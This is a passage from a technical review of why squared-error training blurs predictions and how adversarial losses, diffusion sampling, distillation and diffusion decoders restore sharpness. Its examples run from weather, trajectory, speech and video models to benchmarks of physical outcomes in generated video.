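FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by an average of 6.5%. It also did 8.7% better on averages over larger areas, which the training loss did not directly reward. Its forecasts of tropical cyclone paths were about as accurate as GenCast forecasts made one day closer to the event, partly because FGN forecasts in steps of 6 hours instead of 12. It ran eight times as fast as GenCast because each step needs only one pass through the network.

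FGN and GenCast differ in more than their loss. FGN combines four separately trained networks, each about three times the size of GenCast. But a single smaller network, trained only one step ahead, beat GenCast on almost everything. Some of FGN's humidity maps contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the grid inside the network. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few, so that neighbouring places vary together more than they should.

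### Paths of people and objects

A pedestrian who may pass an oncoming person on either side poses the same problem as the robot with two routes around an obstacle.

In *An Uncertain Future* (2016), Walker, Doersch and colleagues used a VAE to predict, from a single photograph, how every point in the scene would move over the next second. A woman photographed mid-squat may be on her way up or down. The encoder summarised the true motion in eight latent numbers that applied to the whole image. As in FGN, sharing these numbers let distant parts of the scene move together, so the model could move the woman's whole body in one direction.

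Walker and colleagues compared the VAE with a network of the same design that predicted a single motion. On 2,800 test images, the VAE assigned the true motion a higher likelihood, with a negative log-likelihood of 11,082 against 11,463. The difference is about 0.12 for each of the 3,200 numbers in a prediction. The VAE's real advantage may be larger, because the researchers tuned the single-motion network's assumed spread on the test data.

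They also measured the distance between the true motion and the closest sample. With one sample, the single-motion network was closer, as the theory predicts for a network trained on squared error, but the VAE was closer with more than a few samples.

In *Social GAN*, Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018) used an adversarial loss to predict pedestrians' paths. Their generator receives random noise and 3.2 seconds of everyone's movements in a scene, and a discriminator scores the predicted paths. When they first combined the adversarial loss with squared error, the model still predicted roughly the average path, and changing the noise made little difference. They then used the best-of-many loss with 20 samples.

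The table gives the average error in metres for predictions 4.8 seconds ahead. When there are 20 samples, only the closest one counts.

| Model | Samples in the test | Error along the path | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network without a discriminator | 1 | 0.70 | 1.52 |
| Social GAN without the best-of-20 loss | 1 | 0.74 | 1.54 |
| Social GAN without the best-of-20 loss | 20 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
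| Social GAN with the best-of-20 loss | 20 | **0.58** | **1.18** |

With a single sample, the adversarial model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary recurrent network. Drawing 20 samples reduced the error along the path by 0.07 metres, and training with the best-of-20 loss reduced it by another 0.09 metres. However, that loss trains the model to minimise almost exactly the error listed in the table. Gupta and colleagues also did not report results for a model trained with the best-of-20 loss but without a discriminator, so these results do not show what the adversarial loss added.

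*Social Ways* (2019) dropped the squared-error loss because that loss made the samples less varied. It also added a code-recovery loss much like BicycleGAN's and reports that this greatly reduced mode collapse.

Kothari and Alahi (2022), in *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting*, criticise the best-of-many approach both as a loss and as a score. As a loss, it lets every sample except the best one stray far from any likely path or run into other people. As a score, it is easy to do well on, since a simple predictor that spread 20 paths evenly did about as well as the best models of the time. This casts doubt on how much of Social GAN's improvement reflects better predictions.

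Kothari and Alahi still favour an adversarial loss, because it penalises every unrealistic sample. But they found that Social GAN collapsed to one kind of behaviour, and that it and its successors often predicted collisions. Kothari and Alahi blame the discriminators, which did not model how people affect one another at each moment and so could not classify a collision as unrealistic. The discriminator in their own model receives this information, and they also use that discriminator after training to correct poor samples. These changes reduced collisions, and the correction step prevented mode collapse in a test where each past had several recorded futures.

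### Muffled speech

Many speech synthesisers predict the spectrum and pitch of each short slice of sound, and a vocoder then turns these into a waveform. A person can say the same sentence in many slightly different ways. Averaging them flattens the peaks of the spectrum and evens out its changes over time. Speech researchers call this over-smoothing, and it makes the voice sound muffled.

According to *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026), blurring was a central problem for the statistical speech models used before neural networks, and it also affects neural ones. Even a neural vocoder produces blurred speech if it trains only to minimise the distance between generated and natural spectra. The effect is regular enough to help identify fake speech. To train a detector, the researchers imitated it by smoothing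 a description of the spectrum over time with a Gaussian filter. Uncertainty about position blurs a video frame in the same way, but over space instead of time.

Saito, Takamichi and Saruwatari (2017), in *Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis Incorporating Generative Adversarial Networks*, added a discriminator for speech features and trained their synthesiser on a weighted sum of the usual prediction error and the adversarial loss. In both text-to-speech and voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, this produced more natural spectra and pitch than training on prediction error alone. The improvement held for all the settings they tried.

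*Arabic TTS with FastPitch* (2025) also reports a drop in accuracy. Adding a small adversarial loss to an Arabic speech synthesiser slightly increased the absolute and squared distances from the recorded spectra, but it substantially reduced over-smoothing, as measured by the fine detail in the spectrum, and preserved the rhythm and intonation of the speech. The measures of fine detail kept improving after the ordinary prediction errors had stopped falling, so further training would have seemed useless judging by those errors alone.

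## Averaging and adversarial losses in diffusion models

Most current video generators are diffusion models. Researchers train them with squared error, the same loss that blurs direct predictions, but the generated frames are sharp, as are GenCast's weather maps.

The difference lies in what the network receives as input. In training, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ covers the recorded next frame $y$. A network $D$, the denoiser, then has to recover $y$ from this noisy copy and the past frames $x$:

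$$\tilde y = y + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|D(\tilde y, \sigma, x) - y\|^2.$$

The best denoiser is again a conditional mean, but the noisy copy is now part of the condition:

$$D^*(\tilde y, \sigma, x) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \tilde y, x].$$

Some versions predict the noise instead of the frame. Lai and colleagues show that the two are equivalent, since either can be calculated from the other. In both cases, the noisy copy contains a hint about which future occurred. With little noise, the hint is enough to identify that future, so the mean is one sharp frame. The hint barely helps when the noise is heavy, and the mean is then a superposition of the possible futures.

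The squared error never applies to a generated frame, because the model makes that frame from pure noise over many steps and there is no recorded original to compare it with.

Lai and colleagues also describe a diffusion model as a hierarchical VAE whose encoder is fixed, because it only adds noise. This avoids two of the VAE problems described earlier. A fixed encoder cannot collapse during training, and its noisiest codes match the prior almost exactly.

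### The strip at five noise levels

On the strip with two equally likely places, let $a$ and $b$ be the noisy brightness at A and B. The best denoiser gives A a brightness of

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)/\sigma^2}}$$

and B a brightness of $1-w$. If the object is really at A, the median of $a-b$ is 1. The second column below gives the denoiser's output in that typical case. As before, an output is mixed if the weaker future has more than 10% of the weight.

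| Noise $\sigma$ | Brightness at A and B | Mixed outputs | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.51, 0.49 | 100% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.44 | 99.7% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.73, 0.27 | 79% | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.98, 0.02 | 25% | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.7% | 0.004 |

A common way to generate a frame keeps the denoiser's output and shrinks the remaining noise to the next level $\sigma'$:

$$\tilde y' = D + \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,(\tilde y - D).$$

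Suppose the starting noise at $\sigma = 5$ is brighter at A than at B by 3. At the five levels in the table, the denoiser gives A a brightness of 0.53, 0.58, 0.67, 0.89 and 1.00. The first output is nearly the superposition, but each step keeps a little of the imbalance, and the same imbalance has a larger effect on the output as the noise falls. If the starting noise had been brighter at B, the object would have appeared there. Both futures therefore occur equally often, and the finished strip is sharp either way.

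### One step and three steps in DIAMOND

*Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) reports the same thing in the Atari game Boxing. Its system, DIAMOND, trains a game-playing agent entirely on video that a diffusion model predicts from past frames and the agent's actions. In Boxing, the agent controls a white player, and the game controls a black opponent whose movements are hard to predict.

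With one denoising step, the predicted opponent was a blur of several possible positions, while the white player was sharp in the same frame. The agent controlled the white player, and the network received the agent's actions, so only one position was possible for that player. With several steps, both players were sharp. This is a clean comparison because the network, training and frame are the same for both players, and only the uncertainty about their positions differs.

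Alonso and colleagues used three steps for their main results. In Boxing, the agent scored 86.9 when it trained on three-step video and 41.9 when it trained on one-step video. Over the system's ten best games, the average fell from 3.05 to 1.96 times the human level with one-step video. These scores are weaker evidence about blur than the pictures, because the one-step agents had only one training run per game and their results varied a great deal. With one-step video, the score in Asterix rose from 3,699 to 6,687, while the score in Breakout fell from 132.5 to 50.8. Averaging over futures is unlikely to explain the drop in Breakout, since Alonso and colleagues describe that game as deterministic.

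A one-step prediction also depends on what the network learned to output. When noise dominates the input, a network that predicts noise can do well by copying its input, but that output contains almost no information about the frame. DIAMOND's network instead predicts the clean frame when noise is high. Across 1,000 predicted frames of Breakout, it drifted less with one denoising step per frame than a standard noise-predicting model did with ten.

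In *Nano World Models*, Huang, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) also found that predicting noise worked worse than predicting the clean frame on robot videos (LPIPS of 0.225 against 0.184), though the two models used different noise schedules. In another test, their model generated 46 frames of a first-person shooter from four real ones, using its own output as input. Its errors grew with time, but more denoising steps per frame lowered LPIPS throughout.

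### Why blur returns with fewer steps

If generation on the strip stops after the first step, the output is 0.53 at A and 0.47 at B. A second step at $\sigma = 1$ gives 0.66 and 0.34, and a third at $\sigma = 0.25$ gives 0.998 and 0.002. Choosing between two places takes few steps, but a video contains a great many undecided details, and some only become relevant once others are settled.

Lai and colleagues explain that the problem depends on how much noise each step removes. If a step removes only a little, the distribution of possible results has a single peak, and a Gaussian describes it well. If a step removes a lot, the distribution can have several peaks, and a Gaussian centred on its mean falls between them. Early diffusion models therefore typically took 1,000 small steps.

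Every step runs the whole network, so developers try to train a student model to match a slow teacher's output in only one to four steps. One method, consistency distillation, trains the student to predict the finished video directly from any point on the teacher's path. The student must produce the same result from neighbouring points on a path.

In principle, such a student does not have to average, because a teacher that adds no fresh noise turns each starting noise into exactly one video. On the strip, the correct student outputs A whenever the noise is brighter at A and B otherwise. But this rule switches abruptly where the two are equally bright, and a network whose output changes gradually will produce mixtures near the switch. Squared error even favours these mixtures, since it penalises them less than a confident mistake. A video generator would have to learn an enormous number of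 such switches at once, which probably explains much of the blur in one-step students.

*Uncertainty-Aware Consistency Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* (2026) likewise attributes the blur to regression toward the mean. *Alice v1* (2026) describes a video generator that needs four steps. An ablation in that paper uses VBench, a set of automatic measures of video quality, to show how much a second loss can help.

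| Training of the student | VBench score | Observed result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency loss only | 82.1 | Blurry, averaged outputs |
| Score distillation only | 83.5 | Unstable training, mode collapse |
| Both | 91.2 | Sharp and varied videos |

Score distillation uses a second denoiser, trained on the student's own videos. The method adds noise to a student video, then has both this denoiser and the teacher remove it. The difference between their outputs gives the direction in which to change the video to make it more typical of the teacher. Like a discriminator, this tests whether a video belongs to the right distribution, without comparing it with one particular target. Score distillation produces sharp outcomes instead of mixing them as the consistency loss does, but it drops some outcomes that the consistency loss would cover.

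### Adversarial post-training

The other common remedy is a discriminator. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) introduced a method called APT, which turns a slow video model into a one-step generator in two stages:

1. Consistency distillation with squared error trains a network $\hat G$ to cross from pure noise $z$ to a video in one step, given a text prompt $c$. Its videos are very blurry.
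2. The same network becomes the generator of a GAN, $G(z,c) = z - \hat G(z,c,T)$, where $T$ is the highest noise level. Adversarial training then makes the videos sharp.

The first stage is necessary because adversarial training collapsed when applied directly to the diffusion model. The blurry network is a useful starting point. Lotter and colleagues likewise started their adversarial predictor from one trained on squared error.

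APT's discriminator is a copy of the pretrained diffusion model with extra layers that output a score, according to *SeedVR2* (2025), which uses a similar design to restore damaged video in one step. An additional penalty keeps the discriminator stable. Because the discriminator starts with a detailed representation of video from pretraining, it should detect more than blur.

Instability remains a problem. *TurboTalk* (2026), which describes a one-step generator of talking avatars, reports that taking the student directly to one step gave poor results on every measure, while reducing the steps in stages worked much better. The paper attributes this to the large gap between the teacher's videos and those of an untrained one-step student. Arjovsky and Bottou found that a discriminator gives little useful direction when the gap is this large.

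*Towards One-step Causal Video Generation via Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2025) narrows the gap differently. Its discriminator compares the student's own outputs at $n$ and $n+1$ steps, which are two similar sets of videos.

Methods also differ in which examples they give the discriminator as real. The survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes some that use recorded data and others that use the teacher's samples. In SDXL-Lightning, an image model, the discriminator at first also receives the noisy state from which the student started, which ties each output to its starting point. A later phase removes this input, so the student can produce any realistic image that fits the prompt.

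*Uncertainty-Aware Consistency Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* applies the discriminator to activations $h$ from the teacher network and adds a paired layer loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, 1 - D(h_{\text{fake}})) + \lambda\,\|h_{\text{real}} - h_{\text{fake}}\|^2\big].$$

Like any paired loss, the second term favours a compromise when several videos fit the student's input, so the first term has to make the student produce one of them.

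Some fast generators don't need a discriminator. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) removed the adversarial loss from its method and found little change. Without the loss, imaging quality was 0.745 rather than 0.721, and aesthetic quality was 0.719 rather than 0.721. A few steps with a suitable distribution-matching loss may be enough, although *Towards One-step Causal Video Generation via Adversarial Self-Distillation* argues that adversarial losses preserve fine detail better when there are very few steps.

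### The autoencoder around the diffusion model

Most video generators do not run diffusion on pixels, because that would take too much computation. An encoder first compresses the video into latents, the diffusion model generates new latents, and a decoder turns these into frames. The developers usually train the encoder and decoder as a VAE, before the diffusion model, with a mixture of losses that this account has already covered separately. *LeanVAE* (2025) gives a typical version:

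$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}} + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_3\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The pixel loss is the absolute error in both colours and spatial frequencies. The layer loss uses VGG, and the discriminator scores patches. *Latent-Compressed Variational Autoencoder for Video Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same losses except the layer loss.

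This decoder faces the same kind of uncertainty as a model that predicts the future, because compression discards detail and many slightly different videos produce nearly the same latents. With a pixel loss alone, the best decoder outputs the average of those videos. For instance, the average keeps the shape of a coat but blurs the weave of its cloth into a flat colour.

*Latent Diffusion Models with Masked AutoEncoders* (2025) tested the losses on an autoencoder for photographs. With squared error alone, the reconstructions scored well on PSNR and SSIM but poorly on LPIPS and FID. The latents were also too irregular for a diffusion model to generate well. A KL term or similar regulariser corrects this, and adding one lowered PSNR slightly but improved the generated images. A layer loss, added last, greatly improved LPIPS and FID and slightly raised PSNR.

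The adversarial term adds a smaller gain. In *LiveVAE* (2026), a video autoencoder for live streaming, the term lowered LPIPS from 0.057 to 0.049 and PSNR from 34.81 to 34.74 decibels. *LiveVAE* attributes the lower PSNR to sharp textures that depart slightly from pixelwise averages. The drop of 0.07 decibels is tiny compared with the 3 decibels lost to random sampling, presumably because the latents already determine nearly everything in the frame.

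The only discriminator that corrected the blur had already learned to recognise missing fine detail in a network for enlarging photographs. Making 20% of the training data still images had a comparable effect, lowering LPIPS from 0.054 to 0.049 at one resolution, so the discriminator is not the only source of sharp texture.

Removing the pixel loss takes away the most direct constraint keeping colours and positions close to those of the original. It can also make training less stable, as it did for Dosovitskiy and Brox.

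With stronger compression, the decoder must generate more of the detail itself. *LTX-Video* (2025) compresses video by a factor of 192. At that level, the usual pixel and adversarial losses left visible artefacts in scenes with fast motion and fine detail. A modified adversarial loss called Reconstruction GAN significantly reduced these artefacts.

*H3AE* (2025) removes the discriminator and passes the reconstructed video back through the encoder. The loss is the KL divergence between the new latents and the original ones. This is a layer loss that uses the autoencoder's own encoder, and it improved reconstruction without the instability of a GAN. However, if the encoder gives a blurred texture and a sharp one the same latents, the loss is the same for both.

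### Decoders that sample the missing detail

A diffusion decoder addresses the cause more directly by sampling one of the possible originals instead of averaging them. In *PiD*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built one at NVIDIA for still images. It generates pixels from noise, given the latents and the text prompt. It also enlarges the picture, turning latents for a 512 by 512 pixel image into an image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels.

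In training, Lu and colleagues added varying amounts of noise to the latents and gave the decoder the noise level as an input. The noise discourages the decoder from relying so heavily on the latents that it adds no detail of its own. Training on noisy latents also lets the main generator stop early. With one generator, the decoder took over after 24 of 28 steps and supplied the remaining detail.

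The full decoder was slow, so Lu and colleagues distilled it to four steps with score distillation and a small adversarial loss. They measured how well each version reproduced small text and how natural its generated images looked, using NIQE, which scores an image without comparing it to an original.

| Decoder | Steps | PSNR on text (higher is better) | LPIPS on text (lower is better) | NIQE on generated images (lower is better) |
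|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50 | 24.96 | 0.16 | 4.92 |
| Teacher | 25 | 25.00 | 0.18 | 5.43 |
| Teacher | 12 | 25.12 | 0.18 | 6.02 |
| Teacher | 8 | 25.24 | 0.19 | 6.31 |
| Teacher | 4 | **25.70** | 0.21 | 7.00 |
| Distilled student | 4 | 24.19 | **0.09** | **3.50** |

In the teacher's rows, averaging returns as the number of steps falls. PSNR rises while both perceptual scores get worse, as they should if the output moves towards the conditional mean. Numerical error in the sampling alone would be expected to lower PSNR too. The student takes four steps, like the teacher in its last row, but its PSNR is 1.5 decibels lower and its LPIPS is less than half the teacher's. Lu and colleagues did not train a student without the adversarial loss, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from that loss.

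The student produced an image in about 210 milliseconds on an NVIDIA GB200 chip, three to six times as fast as decoding normally and then enlarging the result with a one-step diffusion model. In July 2026, Lu and colleagues released improved versions with more faithful colours and fewer grid patterns in the corners. The diffusion decoder replaces the usual reconstruction recipe, but the fast version uses a discriminator again.

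### Sharp videos with the wrong outcome

None of these methods guarantees that a sharp video shows what would really happen. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with pairs of nearly identical pictures that lead to opposite outcomes. In one picture, for example, a box extends just far enough over the edge of a table to fall, and in the other it sits a few millimetres further back and stays. Each picture contains enough information to determine the outcome, so these futures are not multimodal.

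The full benchmark has 1,680 starting frames. Its basic test uses 300 pairs of these frames, half simulated and half photographic, though many of the photographs are edited or synthetic. Each of 11 video models generated one video per frame, and two AI judges reported what happened in it. A model solved a pair only if both judges found the correct outcome in both videos. Random guessing would solve 25% of pairs.

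The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3%, and no model solved more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs. The models usually showed the same outcome for both pictures, which makes one of the two wrong, so a score below chance doesn't mean they had the physics backwards. This happened in 72% of the clearly judged photographic pairs and 89% of the simulated ones. If the models had guessed blindly on the other 11% of simulated pairs, they would have solved half of those, or 5.5% of all simulated pairs, which is close to the best scores. Because the test used only one video per frame, it cannot show whether a model would have produced the other outcome in a second sample.

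Further tests support the view that the models did not respond to the deciding detail. Luo and colleagues moved objects in equal steps, only one of which changed the true outcome. The video models changed their prediction about as often at the other steps as at the decisive one. A vision-language model, which answered in words, changed its prediction at 61% of the decisive steps and 15% of the others. An AI agent that wrote code to measure the pictures solved 93.3% of the photographic pairs, so the pictures contained the information needed to predict the outcome.

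When the prompt stated the correct outcome, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 solved 73.7% of the pairs. Only one judge scored these videos, which makes the comparison slightly generous, but the gain is far too large for that to explain. The model could generate most of the correct futures but did not infer which one to generate. A discriminator that rewards realistic frames would do little to fix this, since a box that stays on the table looks as real as one that falls.

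Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler skill in *Foresight at the Event Boundary*. They filmed 62 falls of a ball, a cube and a spinning top, stopped each clip either when the object was released or when it hit the surface, and had six video models continue from there. The first and last columns of figures give the share of about 48 clips per model and condition.

| Model | Input | Release shown | Median delay before release | Object moved after impact |
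|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-4.5 | Last frame | 95.8% | 1.73 s | 85.4% |
| Veo 3.1 | Last frame | 95.8% | 0.94 s | 81.2% |
| Cosmos-3 | Short clip | 33.3% | 0.23 s | 100% |
| PhyWorld | Short clip | 33.3% | 0.22 s | 72.9% |
| MAGI-1 | Short clip | 2.1% | – | 36.2% |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | Short clip | 0% | – | 27.1% |

In most continuations by the last four models, the object stayed in the air. In Runway's and Veo's clips it nearly always fell, but late, as a real fall lasted only 0.20 seconds. Some of the delay may come from their input, a single frame, which cannot show that the object is already moving. In 17 of Veo's clips, the video returned to an earlier stage after an impact and the object fell again. Even falls of plausible length could have the wrong motion. The average acceleration in PhyWorld's videos was 3.4 metres per second squared, about a third of the real value.

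Arriaga Santana and colleagues also asked 15 people to predict what would happen from the last frame and a short description. On average, 61% named the recorded outcome as the first consequence of a release, and 47% did so for an impact. These figures understate the agreement, because "fall" and "bounce" counted as different answers even when people had the same sequence in mind. But some cases were ambiguous. In one, the cube stayed still after landing, as 27% had predicted, while 40% had expected the movement that Cosmos-3 and Runway generated.
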